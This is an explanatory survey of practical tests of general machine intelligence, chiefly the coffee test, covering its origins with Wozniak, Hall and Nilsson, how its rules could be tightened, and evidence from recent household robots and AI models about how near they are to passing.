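# The coffee test, the university test, the employment test and other practical tests of general machine intelligence

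## Where the tests came from and what they were meant to show

The coffee, furniture, university and employment tests are proposals for judging whether a machine has human-level intelligence by what it can do in ordinary life. In the coffee test, a robot enters an unfamiliar home and makes coffee. In the furniture test, a machine assembles flat-pack furniture using the printed instructions. A machine passes the university test if it enrols, takes classes as people do and earns a degree. The employment test measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. The proposals date from between 2005 and 2017 and grew largely out of dissatisfaction with the older Turing test.

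### Narrow and general

All four proposals are meant to distinguish general intelligence from narrow AI. A narrow AI system does one kind of task well and needs rebuilding or reprogramming to do another. General intelligence, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI) or human-level AI, is the ability to learn and do about as wide a range of tasks as people can, including unfamiliar ones.

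*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the difference with two IBM machines. Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could not readily apply that skill to anything else unless people reprogrammed it. Watson beat two all-time champions at the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011, but got wrong a question about Chicago's airports that any frequent flier in the United States could have answered. To use Watson's technology for insurance or call-centre work, people would have had to reprogram much of it and score the relevant data themselves. Adams and colleagues compare this to performing brain surgery on a person for each new kind of task.

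Combining many narrow programs does not obviously produce general intelligence. *What is AGI?*, an explainer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a hypothetical "Kludge AI" that combines many of the best narrow programs and ends up terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few. The explainer notes that individual people have a rather similar profile, but the Kludge AI would lack the ability to solve fairly arbitrary problems in fairly arbitrary surroundings and to apply what it learns in one field to another. So whether a system can learn new skills matters more than how many it starts with.

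The term AGI came out of a disagreement among AI researchers. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that some researchers in the late 1990s and early 2000s thought their colleagues had settled for training computers on single tasks such as games, and wanted a name for the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took the name as a put-down of everyone else, and points out that the work on games later helped advance machine intelligence. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, in machines or in people. She argues that different problems call for different abilities, and that these can conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast but plan badly. Her objection applies to the idea of a single inner faculty, but is much weaker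 against the practical tests, which only need to measure the range of tasks a machine can do.

### Judging by accomplishment

An operational test defines having an ability as accomplishing something observable. Driving examiners, for example, judge candidates by watching them drive, without a theory of good driving.

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published a more exact alternative, a mathematical definition in which a system's intelligence is roughly the average reward it achieves across all possible environments, with more weight on environments that have short descriptions. Adams and colleagues thought this useful but saw that it does not define human-level intelligence. Human abilities are broad but biased towards the kinds of environment in which human intelligence develops, and nobody had formalised that class of environments. Adams and colleagues also thought it practically impossible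 to build a comprehensive, detailed scale for something as varied as human intelligence, so they settled for a high-level practical goal.

A good operational test rarely produces a false pass, in which a narrow system meets the test, or a false fail, in which a generally intelligent system does not. If the test were only to serve a stranger a cup of coffee on request, a vending machine would pass it. An experienced cook with both arms in plaster would fail a test that required her to make coffee in a kitchen, but no one would conclude that she lacked intelligence.

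False passes matter to someone who treats success as proof of general intelligence, and false fails matter to someone who treats failure as proof that a machine lacks it. The people who proposed the practical tests did not all want to draw the same inference, and later accounts tend to obscure this difference.

Exams written for people are especially prone to false passes when machines take them. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, explains that the designers of human tests assume the candidates share the basic features of human intelligence. A person who does well on a bar exam can probably do many other things too. Mitchell writes in Scientific American that a machine with the same score may only be reproducing its training data, so the score is a poor guide to whether it could do what a person with that score could do. Tests such as making coffee or holding a job are attractive because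 they measure something closer to the abilities in question.

False fails are harder to identify, because they depend on whether general intelligence includes the use of a body. Moravec's paradox, which dates from 1988, is that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa. Mitchell notes that as machines went on struggling to handle objects, the common definitions of AGI narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. On that newer definition, a highly intelligent program that cannot make coffee because it has no arms is clearly a false fail. Adams and colleagues, by contrast, include physical skills, tool use and navigation in their list of important human competencies, so on their view the same program lacks important abilities.

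### The complaint against the Turing test

The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, is the most famous operational test of machine intelligence. *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023) describes how human judges hold a typed conversation and guess whether they are talking to a person or a machine. If the judges cannot tell that they are talking to a machine, the machine counts as intelligent.

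J. Storrs Hall, an independent scientist and author, set out the usual complaints about the Turing test in the Foresight Institute's report *AGI Roadmap meeting*. He granted that the test had many points in its favour, but said critics thought it set the bar too high and tested the wrong thing, since a machine has to fool a judge as well as show basic intelligence. Because the test requires deception, a machine of very wide ability fails at once if it truthfully answers "I am a computer", while a program built to dodge questions in a human-sounding way may outlast a more capable one.

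The other problem is that the test covers only conversation. A judge can ask about anything, so the test can cover a wide range of knowledge and reasoning. But it can't show whether a machine can find the coffee filters in somebody else's cupboard or do a job for a year.

People who had thought hard about the Turing test disagreed over whether it was too difficult or not difficult enough. In an explainer, MIRI discusses the version used for the Loebner Prize, an annual competition for conversational programs. To win the $100,000 award, a program would probably have to fool half the judges in a thirty-minute conversation and interpret sound and pictures as well. MIRI suggests that even this version is the easiest of four definitions of AGI, below the coffee, university and employment tests.

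Nilsson (2010), in his history of the field, reports that Pat Hayes and Ken Ford argued against both using the Turing test to measure AI's progress and making human-level AI a research aim. They said that programs already outdid people in many areas, that aeroplanes fly without imitating birds, and that the world has no shortage of humans. Nilsson replied that researchers would pursue human-level AI anyway, partly to understand the brain and partly because machines that could do what employers now pay people to do would be worth a great deal of money. The second reason also lies behind the test he had proposed.

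### From the employment test to the furniture test

In a 1995 article called "Eye on the Prize", Nils Nilsson, a Stanford researcher and one of the early leaders of AI, urged his colleagues to put more effort into generally intelligent systems alongside their specialised tools. He called for "habile" systems that could learn to use such tools as people do. Ten years later, in an *AI Magazine* article titled "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", he suggested replacing the Turing test with an employment test and measuring progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can acceptably perform. The Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*, another of Hall's posts, quotes this passage. Nilsson's sample of jobs ranged from geographer and paralegal to dishwasher and roofer's helper.

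Nilsson explains what he meant the test to show most clearly in the abstract of his article, which Adams and colleagues reprint. He claims that real human-level AI would necessarily imply that most of the tasks people perform for pay could be automated. This makes the automation of jobs a consequence of human-level AI, but it could also have other causes. Nilsson recognized this. He did not want researchers to build a special-purpose machine for each job, and argued instead for general-purpose systems that could learn, and that people could teach, any of thousands of jobs. The fraction of jobs that machines can do does not by itself show which approach the builders took. Nilsson returned to the employment test in his lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008), which list it with the Turing test under the question "How would we know?"

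The coffee test began as an offhand remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak in "Three Minutes with Steve Wozniak", an interview published by *PC World* on July 19, 2007. According to MIRI, he predicted that no robot would ever be able to enter a house it didn't know and brew coffee there. Adams and colleagues report that he doubted there would ever be such a robot. In both versions, Wozniak was naming something he expected machines never to do, not proposing a test.

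In October 2009, researchers met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville for a workshop organised by Ben Goertzel, whom Hall credits with coining the term AGI, and Itamar Arel, an engineer at the university. They wanted a roadmap towards AGI and began by looking for tasks that a general intelligence could do but no hand-coded narrow system could. Hall proposed rules for what he called the Wozniak test, in which a robot comes to the door of an ordinary home whose householder has no connection with the robot's builders.

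Hall at first made a modest claim for the test. His Foresight Institute report called it a *pons asinorum* for AGI with a body. The phrase, Latin for "bridge of asses", is an old nickname for an early proposition in Euclid that weak students could not get past. Students had to understand it to go further, but understanding it did not mean they had mastered geometry. In another Foresight Institute post, *AI*, Hall wrote that the test was just meant to sum up the necessary complexity and adaptability in a simple description. By 2012 the claim had grown. Adams and colleagues, including Hall, present coffee-making as demanding enough to be the equivalent of a Turing test for AGI with a body, which sounds much more like proof of general intelligence than a minimum requirement. Both versions assume that programming the movements by hand for every kitchen and every coffeemaker would be impractical.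 That was a reasonable basis for the test in 2009, when hand-coding was the obvious alternative to general learning, but it is weaker for machines that use neither method.

The 2012 paper, by Sam Adams and eleven co-authors, arranges the workshop's ideas as milestones on a map of human development. One axis follows the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of individual growth, from infant grasping and crawling to the abstract reasoning of adolescents and adults. The other follows Lev Vygotsky's account of how children develop through language, teachers and the tools of their culture. The paper refers to seven scenarios but describes them under six headings: learning to play unfamiliar video games, coping with a preschool, working through the grade-school reading curriculum, understanding stories and scenes, studying in a high-school class, and the Wozniak test. Nilsson's goal of machines that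 can do human jobs is at the far end of the map, at full adult intelligence. The map doesn't set an order for reaching the milestones, because rival approaches to AI acquire the same abilities in very different orders. The paper also treats the coffee test as a special case of the employment test. Hall had made the same connection in Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*, where he noted that the coffee test is already part of one job on Nilsson's list, maid and housekeeping cleaner.

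Adams and colleagues did not want anyone to rely on a single scenario, so they recommended a few dozen related tasks in an environment drawn from a broad class, such as an arbitrary preschool that the builders had not picked in advance. They listed 14 areas of competence and suggested that good results on tasks covering half of them, in several scenarios, would justify a claim to very substantial progress. They recognized that a developer could still cheat by writing a separate program for each task and adding a switch to choose among them. They offered a partial answer, which was that many of the tasks require learning, so the separate programs would have to do a good deal of learning themselves.

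Scientific American has since mentioned the coffee test without the other tests it was presented with, and notes that people often attribute it to Wozniak.

Goertzel proposed the university test, which he called the robot college student test, in the same year as the roadmap paper. As MIRI quotes him, he would say we had created an artificial general intelligence once a robot could enrol at a human university, take classes in the same way as humans and get its degree. Passing is meant to establish that a machine has general intelligence, so false passes are a bigger problem for this test than for Hall's original hurdle. MIRI ranks it as probably harder than making coffee and easier than Nilsson's employment test. It leans towards Nilsson's test as its working definition of AGI, but expects to choose another as AGI gets closer.

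The furniture test, also known as the Ikea test, reached a wider public in 2017. It again required only one household chore, with printed instructions instead of a householder to question. People have continued to propose new tests since then. The title of Suleyman's 2023 article gives his, which is whether an AI can make $1 million.

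## The coffee test: what the robot has to do

Hall set out the full rules of the coffee test in his 2009 report for the Foresight Institute, and Adams and colleagues reprinted them in 2012 with a few small changes. The testers put a robot at the door of a typical house or apartment. It must find the doorbell or knocker, or just knock. When the householder answers, the robot must explain itself and go in once she invites it. It must then find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make coffee to her taste and serve it in another room. It may ask her questions, and Hall thought it would sometimes have to, but nobody may help it physically.

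The householder has agreed to the test but has no special knowledge of AI or robotics. She is also a stranger to the team, so the team can't choose a convenient kitchen, clear the counter beforehand or coach her to use phrases the robot handles well.

### From the doorstep to the cup

At the door, the robot has to find the bell by sight, press it and tell a stranger why it has come. It also needs some social judgement, because Adams and colleagues want it to respond sensibly if it has knocked on the wrong door, if nobody is home or if the householder would rather not let it in. A robot that forced its way in would fail even if it went on to make good coffee.

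The robot has to find the kitchen without a map and without bumping into people, walls, furniture or pets. The householder may point down the hall or lead the way, and the robot has to understand which she is doing.

In the kitchen, the robot has to recognise objects and search for the ones it can't see, opening cupboards and remembering which ones it has tried. To brew the coffee, it has to plan everything from the path of its hand to the order of the steps. Hall thought that pouring from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup might also require it to model the physics and correct its movements as it went. Some of the equipment may be missing. Adams and colleagues point out that a drip pot still works without its top but a percolator doesn't. The robot could know this either by simulating what the water would do or by having observed enough pots.

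To make the coffee to someone's taste, the robot has to understand language and draw inferences. *VLABench* (2024), a set of simulated tasks for robots that follow verbal instructions, separates this from the physical handling. For a black coffee, the robot places the cup and operates the machine. If asked for a sweet coffee, it must also infer that the coffee needs sugar, and if asked for a latte, it must know that a latte is coffee with milk. A real householder can also tell the robot what she likes, which is presumably one reason Hall thought questions necessary. Finally, the robot has to carry a full, hot cup through a doorway to a person.

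In another post for the Foresight Institute, Hall distinguished skills, such as pouring coffee, from "meta-skills", such as recognising which skill a situation calls for. He believed that programmers could come close to writing any specific skill that a typical person could learn, and that the big advance would be a robot that coordinated all its skills in a home nobody had prepared for it. In the coffee test, as Hall put it, "the robot has to find the problems as well as to solve them", whereas in most AI projects the researchers define the task and arrange the setting.

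### The popular version

People usually quote a much shorter version. As MIRI describes it, crediting a 2012 paper by Goertzel and colleagues, the robot has to go into an average American house and figure out how to make coffee, which includes identifying the machine, working out what the buttons do and finding the coffee in the cabinet.

The short version leaves out the doorstep, the householder, her taste in coffee and the other room. It also leaves out the ban on physical help and the rule that the home must belong to someone unconnected with the team, so it would allow a test in an engineer's own kitchen. These omissions change what counts as a pass. Sprudge, a coffee news site, describes a humanoid robot that learned to operate a pod machine from 10 hours of video, but somebody first had to put the cup in position and fill the water tank, both of which Hall's rules forbid.

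The short version is harder in one respect, though. It requires the robot to "figure out" how to make coffee, while Hall's rules cover only the result. A robot could satisfy Hall's rules without figuring anything out if it had already learned the controls of every coffeemaker on the market, or if it asked the householder which button to press.

### Could a narrow robot pass?

Adams and colleagues claim that the test would be extremely difficult to cheat. They argue that the only reasonably cheap approach is to build general learning skills, and that a robot with those skills could also learn any similar household chore.

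Hall's original argument for this was a little odd. He granted that programmers could hand-code most of the skills, but said it would be much cheaper to build a coffeemaker into the robot. Anyone who only wanted coffee would do that, so only someone who wanted a general household robot would teach it about cupboards. This may be right about customers, but a team that wanted to pass the test for publicity would still have a reason to hand-code the skills.

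The robot with the built-in coffeemaker might arguably have passed under the 2009 wording, since Hall only required it to locate supplies and equipment. Adams and colleagues wrote "local" supplies and equipment, which seems to rule out a robot that brings its own. They also dropped the argument about the built-in machine.

Hall allowed a more serious shortcut, a database of coffeemakers. He thought a robot might well carry data on every model ever manufactured, but that counters, containers and coffee grounds vary too much for anyone to program all the movements. Fifty kinds of machine, twenty kinds of container and ten counter layouts already make 10,000 combinations. The database seems to conflict with another requirement in the 2012 paper, that a system under test should not be able to rely on a fixed library of objects. Testing the robot in a home with an old or broken machine would at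 least make the database less useful.

Developers now mostly have robots learn their movements from recordings of people instead. The Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job*, from June 2026, describes Fernando Flores, who works for Encord, a San Francisco startup. He can spend eight hours a day guiding robot arms through the same coffee pour, moving the mug and changing what is on the counter to vary the task. Encord has also built a replica of an American home. Other companies film people cooking in their own kitchens. Jacobs reports in *The age of household robots might finally be here* that some have people do real chores in $400 gloves fitted with sensors.

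Encord charges up to $1,000 an hour for its data, so a thousand hours of coffee-making would cost at most $1 million. The robotics industry can clearly afford that, since the research firm CB Insights puts investment in robotics in 2026 at $10 billion.

A robot that learned this way would also have to cope with a new home. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), researchers at Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes trained robots to imitate people doing one task at a time, such as pouring water from a bottle into a mug. Adding new places and objects to the training data helped far more than adding demonstrations with the same ones. The researchers suggest collecting 50 demonstrations in each of about 32 places, with a different object in each place. In one afternoon, four people collected enough data for two further tasks, folding towels and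 unplugging a charger, and the robots then succeeded about 90% of the time in eight new places.

This comes close to a counterexample to the economic argument. The training was cheap and carried over to new places, but not to new chores, a problem the researchers deliberately left aside. Learning to pour water this way doesn't teach a robot to handle towels. Eight places is also a small sample, and the tasks are far shorter than the coffee test. Still, the evidence shows that training a robot to do one task anywhere can be much cheaper than training it to do any task.

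Another new approach gives Hall's view more support. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes a robot whose developers let GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model, direct five ready-made skills in a kitchen from which they had no training data. Teams that do this get general reasoning but depend on someone else's model. If this turns out to be the most economical way to pass, Hall will have been right that the most economical way relies on general abilities, though the robot's builders won't have needed to create them.

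MIRI uses two examples to argue that we should expect shortcuts nobody has thought of. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour, but Deep Blue proved them wrong. Google's driverless car relied on precise maps of almost every road in the country, which researchers in the 1960s would have considered cheating. In the coffee test, the house must be unfamiliar, so a team can't map it beforehand, but the team can still collect data in ten thousand other houses.

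Hall's argument could still be a good prediction. Customers want a robot that does many chores, so companies will probably collect data on many chores, and the first robot to pass may well do the laundry too. But a test of general intelligence has to be one that a narrow robot can't pass, even if a determined team builds it for that purpose, and it now looks affordable to build a robot that has learned only to make coffee.

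In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet draws a weaker conclusion from a pass than Adams and colleagues do. He says a robot that could make coffee in a random kitchen might show "broad generalization", the ability to handle a wide class of related tasks and settings, including situations its creators could not have foreseen. He reserves "generality" for systems that can deal with entirely new kinds of task across the range of human experience. Even the weaker conclusion is doubtful for a robot with data on coffee-making from thousands of kitchens, because its makers would have foreseen most of what it met.

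### A ten-year-old with a week's practice

Hall compared the robot with a child. He wrote that most 10-year-olds can make coffee reliably after a little experience. He guessed that after a week of demonstrations and practice with various methods in various homes, a child could make coffee in the vast majority of homes. Adams and colleagues repeated the estimate but dropped the words "I would guess". Neither Hall nor his co-authors cited any trial with children.

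The comparison is still useful because it suggests how much practice a generally intelligent system should need. A week of lessons is perhaps 40 hours. A robot that needs thousands of hours of practice at making coffee is learning very differently from the child.

But it would be unfair to count only the week, because a 10-year-old has had about 50,000 waking hours (14 a day) to learn how cupboards open and liquids pour. By that standard, it seems reasonable to give a robot plenty of general household data and restrict only the data about coffee. The organisers could ask for a robot that had never been shown coffee-making, give it a week of lessons and then send it to the homes. It would have to learn the job during the test period, which is much closer to what Hall wanted to measure. This would be difficult to enforce, because companies would have to search their recordings for coffee, and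 a robot that uses a language model would already have learned from many written instructions.

### What the rules leave open

Adams and colleagues warn that a poorly specified test may produce a convincing demonstration that nobody else can repeat. Hall's rules have this problem. They don't fix the number of homes, the time limit, the number of attempts or the pass mark. They also don't cover spills and breakages, and only partly cover help from people.

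The test leaves open how many questions the robot may ask. A householder who answers them all could end up talking it through the whole job, button by button, and doing the planning herself. The organisers could have a few people make coffee in the same homes, count the questions they ask, and limit the robot to about the same number.

Hall also said nothing about teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. He may have thought it too obvious to mention in 2009, but it needs mentioning now. In The Straits Times' *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask* (2026), Chris Matthieu of the camera maker RealSense says most humanoid robots people see either have a remote operator or stick to very specific paths and chores. A sensible rule would let the robot use remote computers but forbid people from controlling or advising it, with an outside observer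 monitoring the connection.

The LessWrong post *Can Claude teach me to make coffee* gives a rough guess that an experienced person would need about 7 minutes in an unfamiliar house, getting the milk and sugar ready while the kettle boils. A time limit of half an hour would therefore be generous and would leave time for a slow drip machine. The clock should start at the door, so that time the robot spends exploring and mapping the home counts.

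### Retries, spills and the reliability of each step

To see why retries matter, suppose the test has ten steps: getting someone to answer the door, getting invited in, finding the kitchen, finding the coffee, finding a machine and a cup, adding the water, adding the coffee, brewing, pouring with any milk or sugar, and carrying the cup to the householder. If the robot has a 95% chance of succeeding at each step, independently of the others, its chance of completing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To complete the whole task 95% of the time, it needs a success rate of about 99.5% per step, or one failure in about 200 steps.

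Ten is also a low count. Chip.pl's *Figure Helix 02, humanoidalny robot sterowany przez zintegrowaną sieć neuronową* (2026) describes a company demonstration in which a robot emptied and loaded a dishwasher in four minutes, using 61 separate actions. The table gives whole-task success for both counts.

| Success at each step | Ten steps | 61 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 60% | 4% |
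| 99% | 90% | 54% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 94% |

In practice, failures often occur together. A dark kitchen makes every step harder, so the robot's failures may be concentrated in a few bad homes. If ten steps each succeed in 95% of homes, whole-task success could be anywhere from 50%, if no home has more than one failure, to 95%, if all the failures occur in the same homes.

Retries change the result far more. If the robot notices each failure and gets one more try with the same 95% chance, it succeeds at 99.75% of steps and completes all ten about 98% of the time. This only works for mistakes it can undo, such as dropping a spoon, and not for breaking a glass pot. The robot may also have seen few examples of recovering from mistakes in training. Flores deletes the record when he spills because Encord's customers want clean data, and a robot trained only on clean pours may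 handle a spill badly.

The organisers could give the robot one visit to each home and let it repeat steps as often as necessary within the half hour. Hall bans physical help, so the attempt fails if someone has to step in. A breakage, a scald or a puddle left on the floor should count against the robot, but not a spill that it wipes up. The LessWrong author uses a similar standard, counting a mistake as a failure if a robot butler that typically made it would be unemployable.

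### How many homes

One success in one home shows very little. A robot that fails in most homes will still succeed in some, and its makers may release only the video of a success.

Suppose instead that a robot succeeds in thirty homes out of thirty. If its true success rate were 90%, it would do this only about 4% of the time, since 0.9³⁰ is about 0.04. So at 95% confidence, the result shows only that the true rate is above about 90.5%. To show a rate above 95% at the same confidence, the robot would need 59 successes in a row, and to show one above 99%, it would need 299.

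Hall's phrase about the child, "the vast majority of homes", fits a pass mark of 90% fairly well. Thirty homes without a failure would be enough for the organisers to be confident that the robot's true success rate was above 90%, but a robot with a true rate of 95% would pass only about one time in five. Allowing up to two failures in 61 homes would give the same confidence, and the same robot would pass about two times in five. The organisers should set the number of homes beforehand, because a team that can keep adding homes until the results look good will sometimes pass by luck.

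These calculations also depend on how the organisers choose the homes. Hall wrote in a second report for the Foresight Institute that the robot should be able to make coffee in "any randomly-chosen home". But people who volunteer to let a robot in may have tidier kitchens or newer machines than their neighbours, and the result only applies to homes like theirs. Making five cups in each of six kitchens still tests the robot in only six homes, so the organisers can't enlarge the sample by repeating the test in the same place.

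## How close robots have come to passing the coffee test

Nobody appears to have published a run of the full coffee test by early December 2026. Robots have made coffee, found things in unfamiliar kitchens and done chores in homes they had never entered. But these were separate trials, and the robots' builders ran and scored most of them. On present evidence, a robot would struggle most with an unfamiliar coffeemaker and with getting every step right in a single visit.

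### How the robots choose their movements

Many of the latest household robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. Developers start with a network that has already learned from web data to connect pictures with words, then train it on recordings of robots doing chores, often with a person steering the robot. Each example contains the camera images (o), the instruction (ℓ) and the short run of movements that came next (a). *π0.5*, by Black, Brown and colleagues, describes training as a search for the network settings θ that maximize the average of log π_θ(a | o, ℓ), so that the network gives a high probability to the recorded movements. The robot then feeds its current camera images to the trained model, gets back the next run of movements, carries out part of it and repeats the process with new images.

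*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model from the same company, Physical Intelligence. The model produces 50 small movements at a time, about one second's worth on most of the company's robots, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before switching to a new set. For longer jobs, both models first put the next step into words, such as "pick up the plate", and then produce movements for that step alone.

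A robot of this kind should do well in situations that its recordings cover, but the coffee test measures how well it handles unfamiliar ones.

### Coffee on a machine the robot knows

The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* (2025) describes a robot that searches a kitchen much as Hall wanted. A team led by Ruaridh Mon-Williams, a PhD student, built it around an arm with seven movable joints. After receiving a verbal instruction, the robot looks for a mug and works out how to open drawers with unfamiliar mechanisms. It then measures coffee from a jar and mixes it with water from a kettle, adjusting its movements if someone bumps or moves the mug.

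The research appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, but the university's announcement doesn't include the number of attempts or the success rate. The robot doesn't use a coffeemaker, which may be the most difficult object in the kitchen. It also mixes coffee and water in a set ratio, so the demonstration is little evidence that it could make coffee to someone's taste.

Sunday Robotics' wheeled robot Memo can use an espresso machine. In a demonstration Jacobs describes, held in a kitchen in Mountain View, California, Memo fills the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the grounds), presses the coffee down with controlled force and locks the basket into the machine. It then places a cup, starts the brew and delivers the espresso to the drinker. Memo covers the handling at the end of the coffee test better than the Edinburgh robot does. But the demonstration shows only that Memo can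 make espresso at least once, in a kitchen where the company could presumably choose the machine and arrange the supplies.

Physical Intelligence has tested espresso-making more systematically. It had previously built a specialist model for the task by fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a robot practises and is trained to favour whatever worked. Ai and colleagues compared this specialist with π0.7, which makes espresso, folds laundry and builds boxes with the same network and no extra training for each task. They found π0.7 performed about as well at espresso, and folded more laundry and built more boxes per hour. They report success rates often above 90% for tasks in its training data.

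That fits Hall's prediction that the robot to pass his test would be a general household robot. It doesn't show that π0.7 could pass, because its training data included espresso-making.

### Holson's challenges

Robots can now learn a single task quickly once a company decides to collect data for it. The roboticist Benjie Holson set a series of household challenges, known as the Robot Olympics, that demanded more dexterity than robots usually showed. One was to unlock something with a key, which he called "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing". Others included making a peanut butter sandwich, turning a shirt inside out and getting through a door.

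In *Where Autonomy Works*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed Physical Intelligence's attempts at the challenges. By February 2026 the company had shown robots doing several of them, most with less than nine hours of new data. But the average success rate was about 52%, and the robot took about five times as long as a person to use a key. It also turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, and Rivière and Denain suspect that the company had trained it on those particular locks.

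Two months later, π0.7 came close to the specialist models on the sandwich, shirt and door tasks without task-specific training. Ai and colleagues measured this by task progress, which gives partial credit. A robot that completed nine of the ten steps in making a sandwich and then dropped it on the floor would score 90%, despite failing the task. So robots completed Holson's challenges in demonstrations within months, but they are taking longer to do them reliably.

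### Coffee on a machine it doesn't know

Hall's robot has to operate whatever coffeemaker the householder owns. In February 2026 Rivière and Denain listed new appliance interfaces among the problems still unsolved even in the household tasks that robots did best. They had found robots using kitchen appliances other than dishwashers only in limited ways, such as closing a microwave.

Some older reports also claim success with coffee machines. Mehr News Agency's *روباتی که «یاد می گیرد» چگونه از قهوه ساز استفاده کند* describes a Cornell University robot that learned to use a coffee machine it had not seen before, drawing on an online database of other robots' movements. The report gives no trial numbers, so it is hard to tell how often this worked or how different the new machine was.

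π0.7 provides better evidence. It could press down the plunger of a French press, and scoop rice into a rice cooker, although Physical Intelligence had collected no robot data for either task. These are short actions. When the researchers wanted the robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a job of several stages that can take up to five minutes, they found that simply asking it to do so would not work.

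The robot did succeed when a person coached it through the job with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer", which π0.7 followed far better than earlier models had. With coaching, it could also unload the air fryer and toast a bagel. The researchers then used the coaching instructions to train a second model that generates the robot's next instruction. With this model, the robot did the jobs by itself about as well as it had with a coach.

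This is an impressive way to teach a robot, but it would be a doubtful pass in the coffee test. That much help would exceed any sensible limit on what the robot may ask the householder. An appliance is also no longer unfamiliar once somebody has coached the robot through using it and trained the robot on the result.

It is also unclear how unfamiliar the air fryer was. π0.7's training data included similar appliances, both in videos of people and in data from outside the company. Ai and colleagues admit that they often can't tell whether a task is really new because there is so much training data. They report success rates of 60% to 80% for the tasks and task-robot combinations they count as new.

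Other tests suggest that appliances are even harder for robots. *PAIR* (2026), a benchmark of household requests that people supplied in a survey, includes control panels modelled on those of commercial appliances. Six variants of vision-language-action models attempted 120 episodes and completed none. The average request needed 9.9 subtasks, so early failures ruined later steps. For example, a robot has to pick up food and open an appliance's door before it can put the food inside. The models usually failed before that point and completed only 1.2% of the "place" subtasks. They also had difficulty pressing small buttons.

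A human operator had completed all these tasks, so they were possible. The choice of tasks and models probably explains much of the contrast with π0.7's results. Even so, a robot is likely to perform better on appliances its own company selected than in a stranger's kitchen.

### Knowing what to do and being able to do it

A robot can fail the coffee test because it doesn't know what to do next or because it can't carry out the movement. One way to separate these causes is to have a person physically follow an AI model's instructions.

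A Londoner tried the coffee test in his own flat with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models. He sent it photographs from his phone, and it told him where to go and what to do. The flat was new to Claude. It first sent him to the living room, and once he reached the kitchen it mistook a Thermos mug for a French press and a tub of cocoa for instant coffee, though it asked for a closer picture before he used the cocoa. It never found the kettle, because the kettle wasn't in any of the pictures and Claude didn't ask him to look around the whole room. He boiled water in a saucepan instead, and had to move the pan himself because Claude had confused the burners. He did manage to make black coffee, but he didn't enjoy it.

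One reader counted three mistakes that Claude couldn't have recovered from without human help. That is a poor result for a task people find easy, and none of the mistakes involved manual dexterity. Claude had a reasonable idea of how to make coffee in general, but a much worse idea of what was in this kitchen and where.

Others have since repeated the exercise at home with other models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview made no real mistakes in one small, fairly tidy apartment. GPT-5.5 finished in six minutes in another, and its only plausible failure was not saying to open the kettle before turning on the tap. The newer Claude models Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 did badly for someone with an espresso machine, and one of them misidentified the power button and concluded that the machine was broken. Each of these was a single attempt in a different kitchen, judged by the owner. They suggest that some models can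 now plan the job in an easy kitchen, but they don't establish a success rate.

Instructions such as "put two spoonfuls in the mug" make a robot's planning look more complete than it is. A person who hears this knows how to hold the spoon and when the mug is about to tip over, but a robot has to get that knowledge from somewhere else.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has now directed real robots. The kitchen robot with five ready-made skills is a Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, and belongs to HomeBody, a project at Stanford University and Caltech. According to Berliner Zeitung, the robot first explored a kitchen with cameras and a laser scanner, and Astra used the results to build a digital copy of the room. The copy serves as a memory of where things are when the robot can't see them, which addresses the weakness that kept Claude from getting a kettle.

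The robot then carried out two tasks. In one, it gathered bags of coffee on the kitchen island and threw away cartons of spoiled milk and juice. In the other, a person asked for some medicine without saying where it was, and the robot searched its stored images, found the right drawer, opened it and handed over the pills. If its hand misses an object, the robot tries another grip or moves, and if that fails, Astra makes a new plan.

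HomeBody comes close to the search that Hall had in mind. But the team has shown only these two tasks, in one laboratory kitchen, and has not reported a success rate. The robot stands still while Astra processes, its finger motors overheat, and parts of the video run at 14 times normal speed. Berliner Zeitung also reports a test by the non-profit RoboCurve in which Astra used two robot arms to put a red block in a bowl. Astra succeeded in 19 out of 20 attempts, compared with 8 for Claude Fable 5.1. On a harder task, Astra succeeded in only 2 out of 20.

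*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports a much broader set of tests, on 12 existing benchmarks and eight combinations of real robot equipment. Astra did extremely well on the benchmarks when it could study demonstrations first and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. On RoboDojo, the extra steps roughly tripled its success rate, to 81.9%, because it could notice a mistake and try again. Demonstrations and extra steps helped much less on real robots, where safety rules and mechanical limits make it hard to keep trying and demonstrations are expensive to collect. Astra was good at picking things up from a table but still had difficulty with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks.

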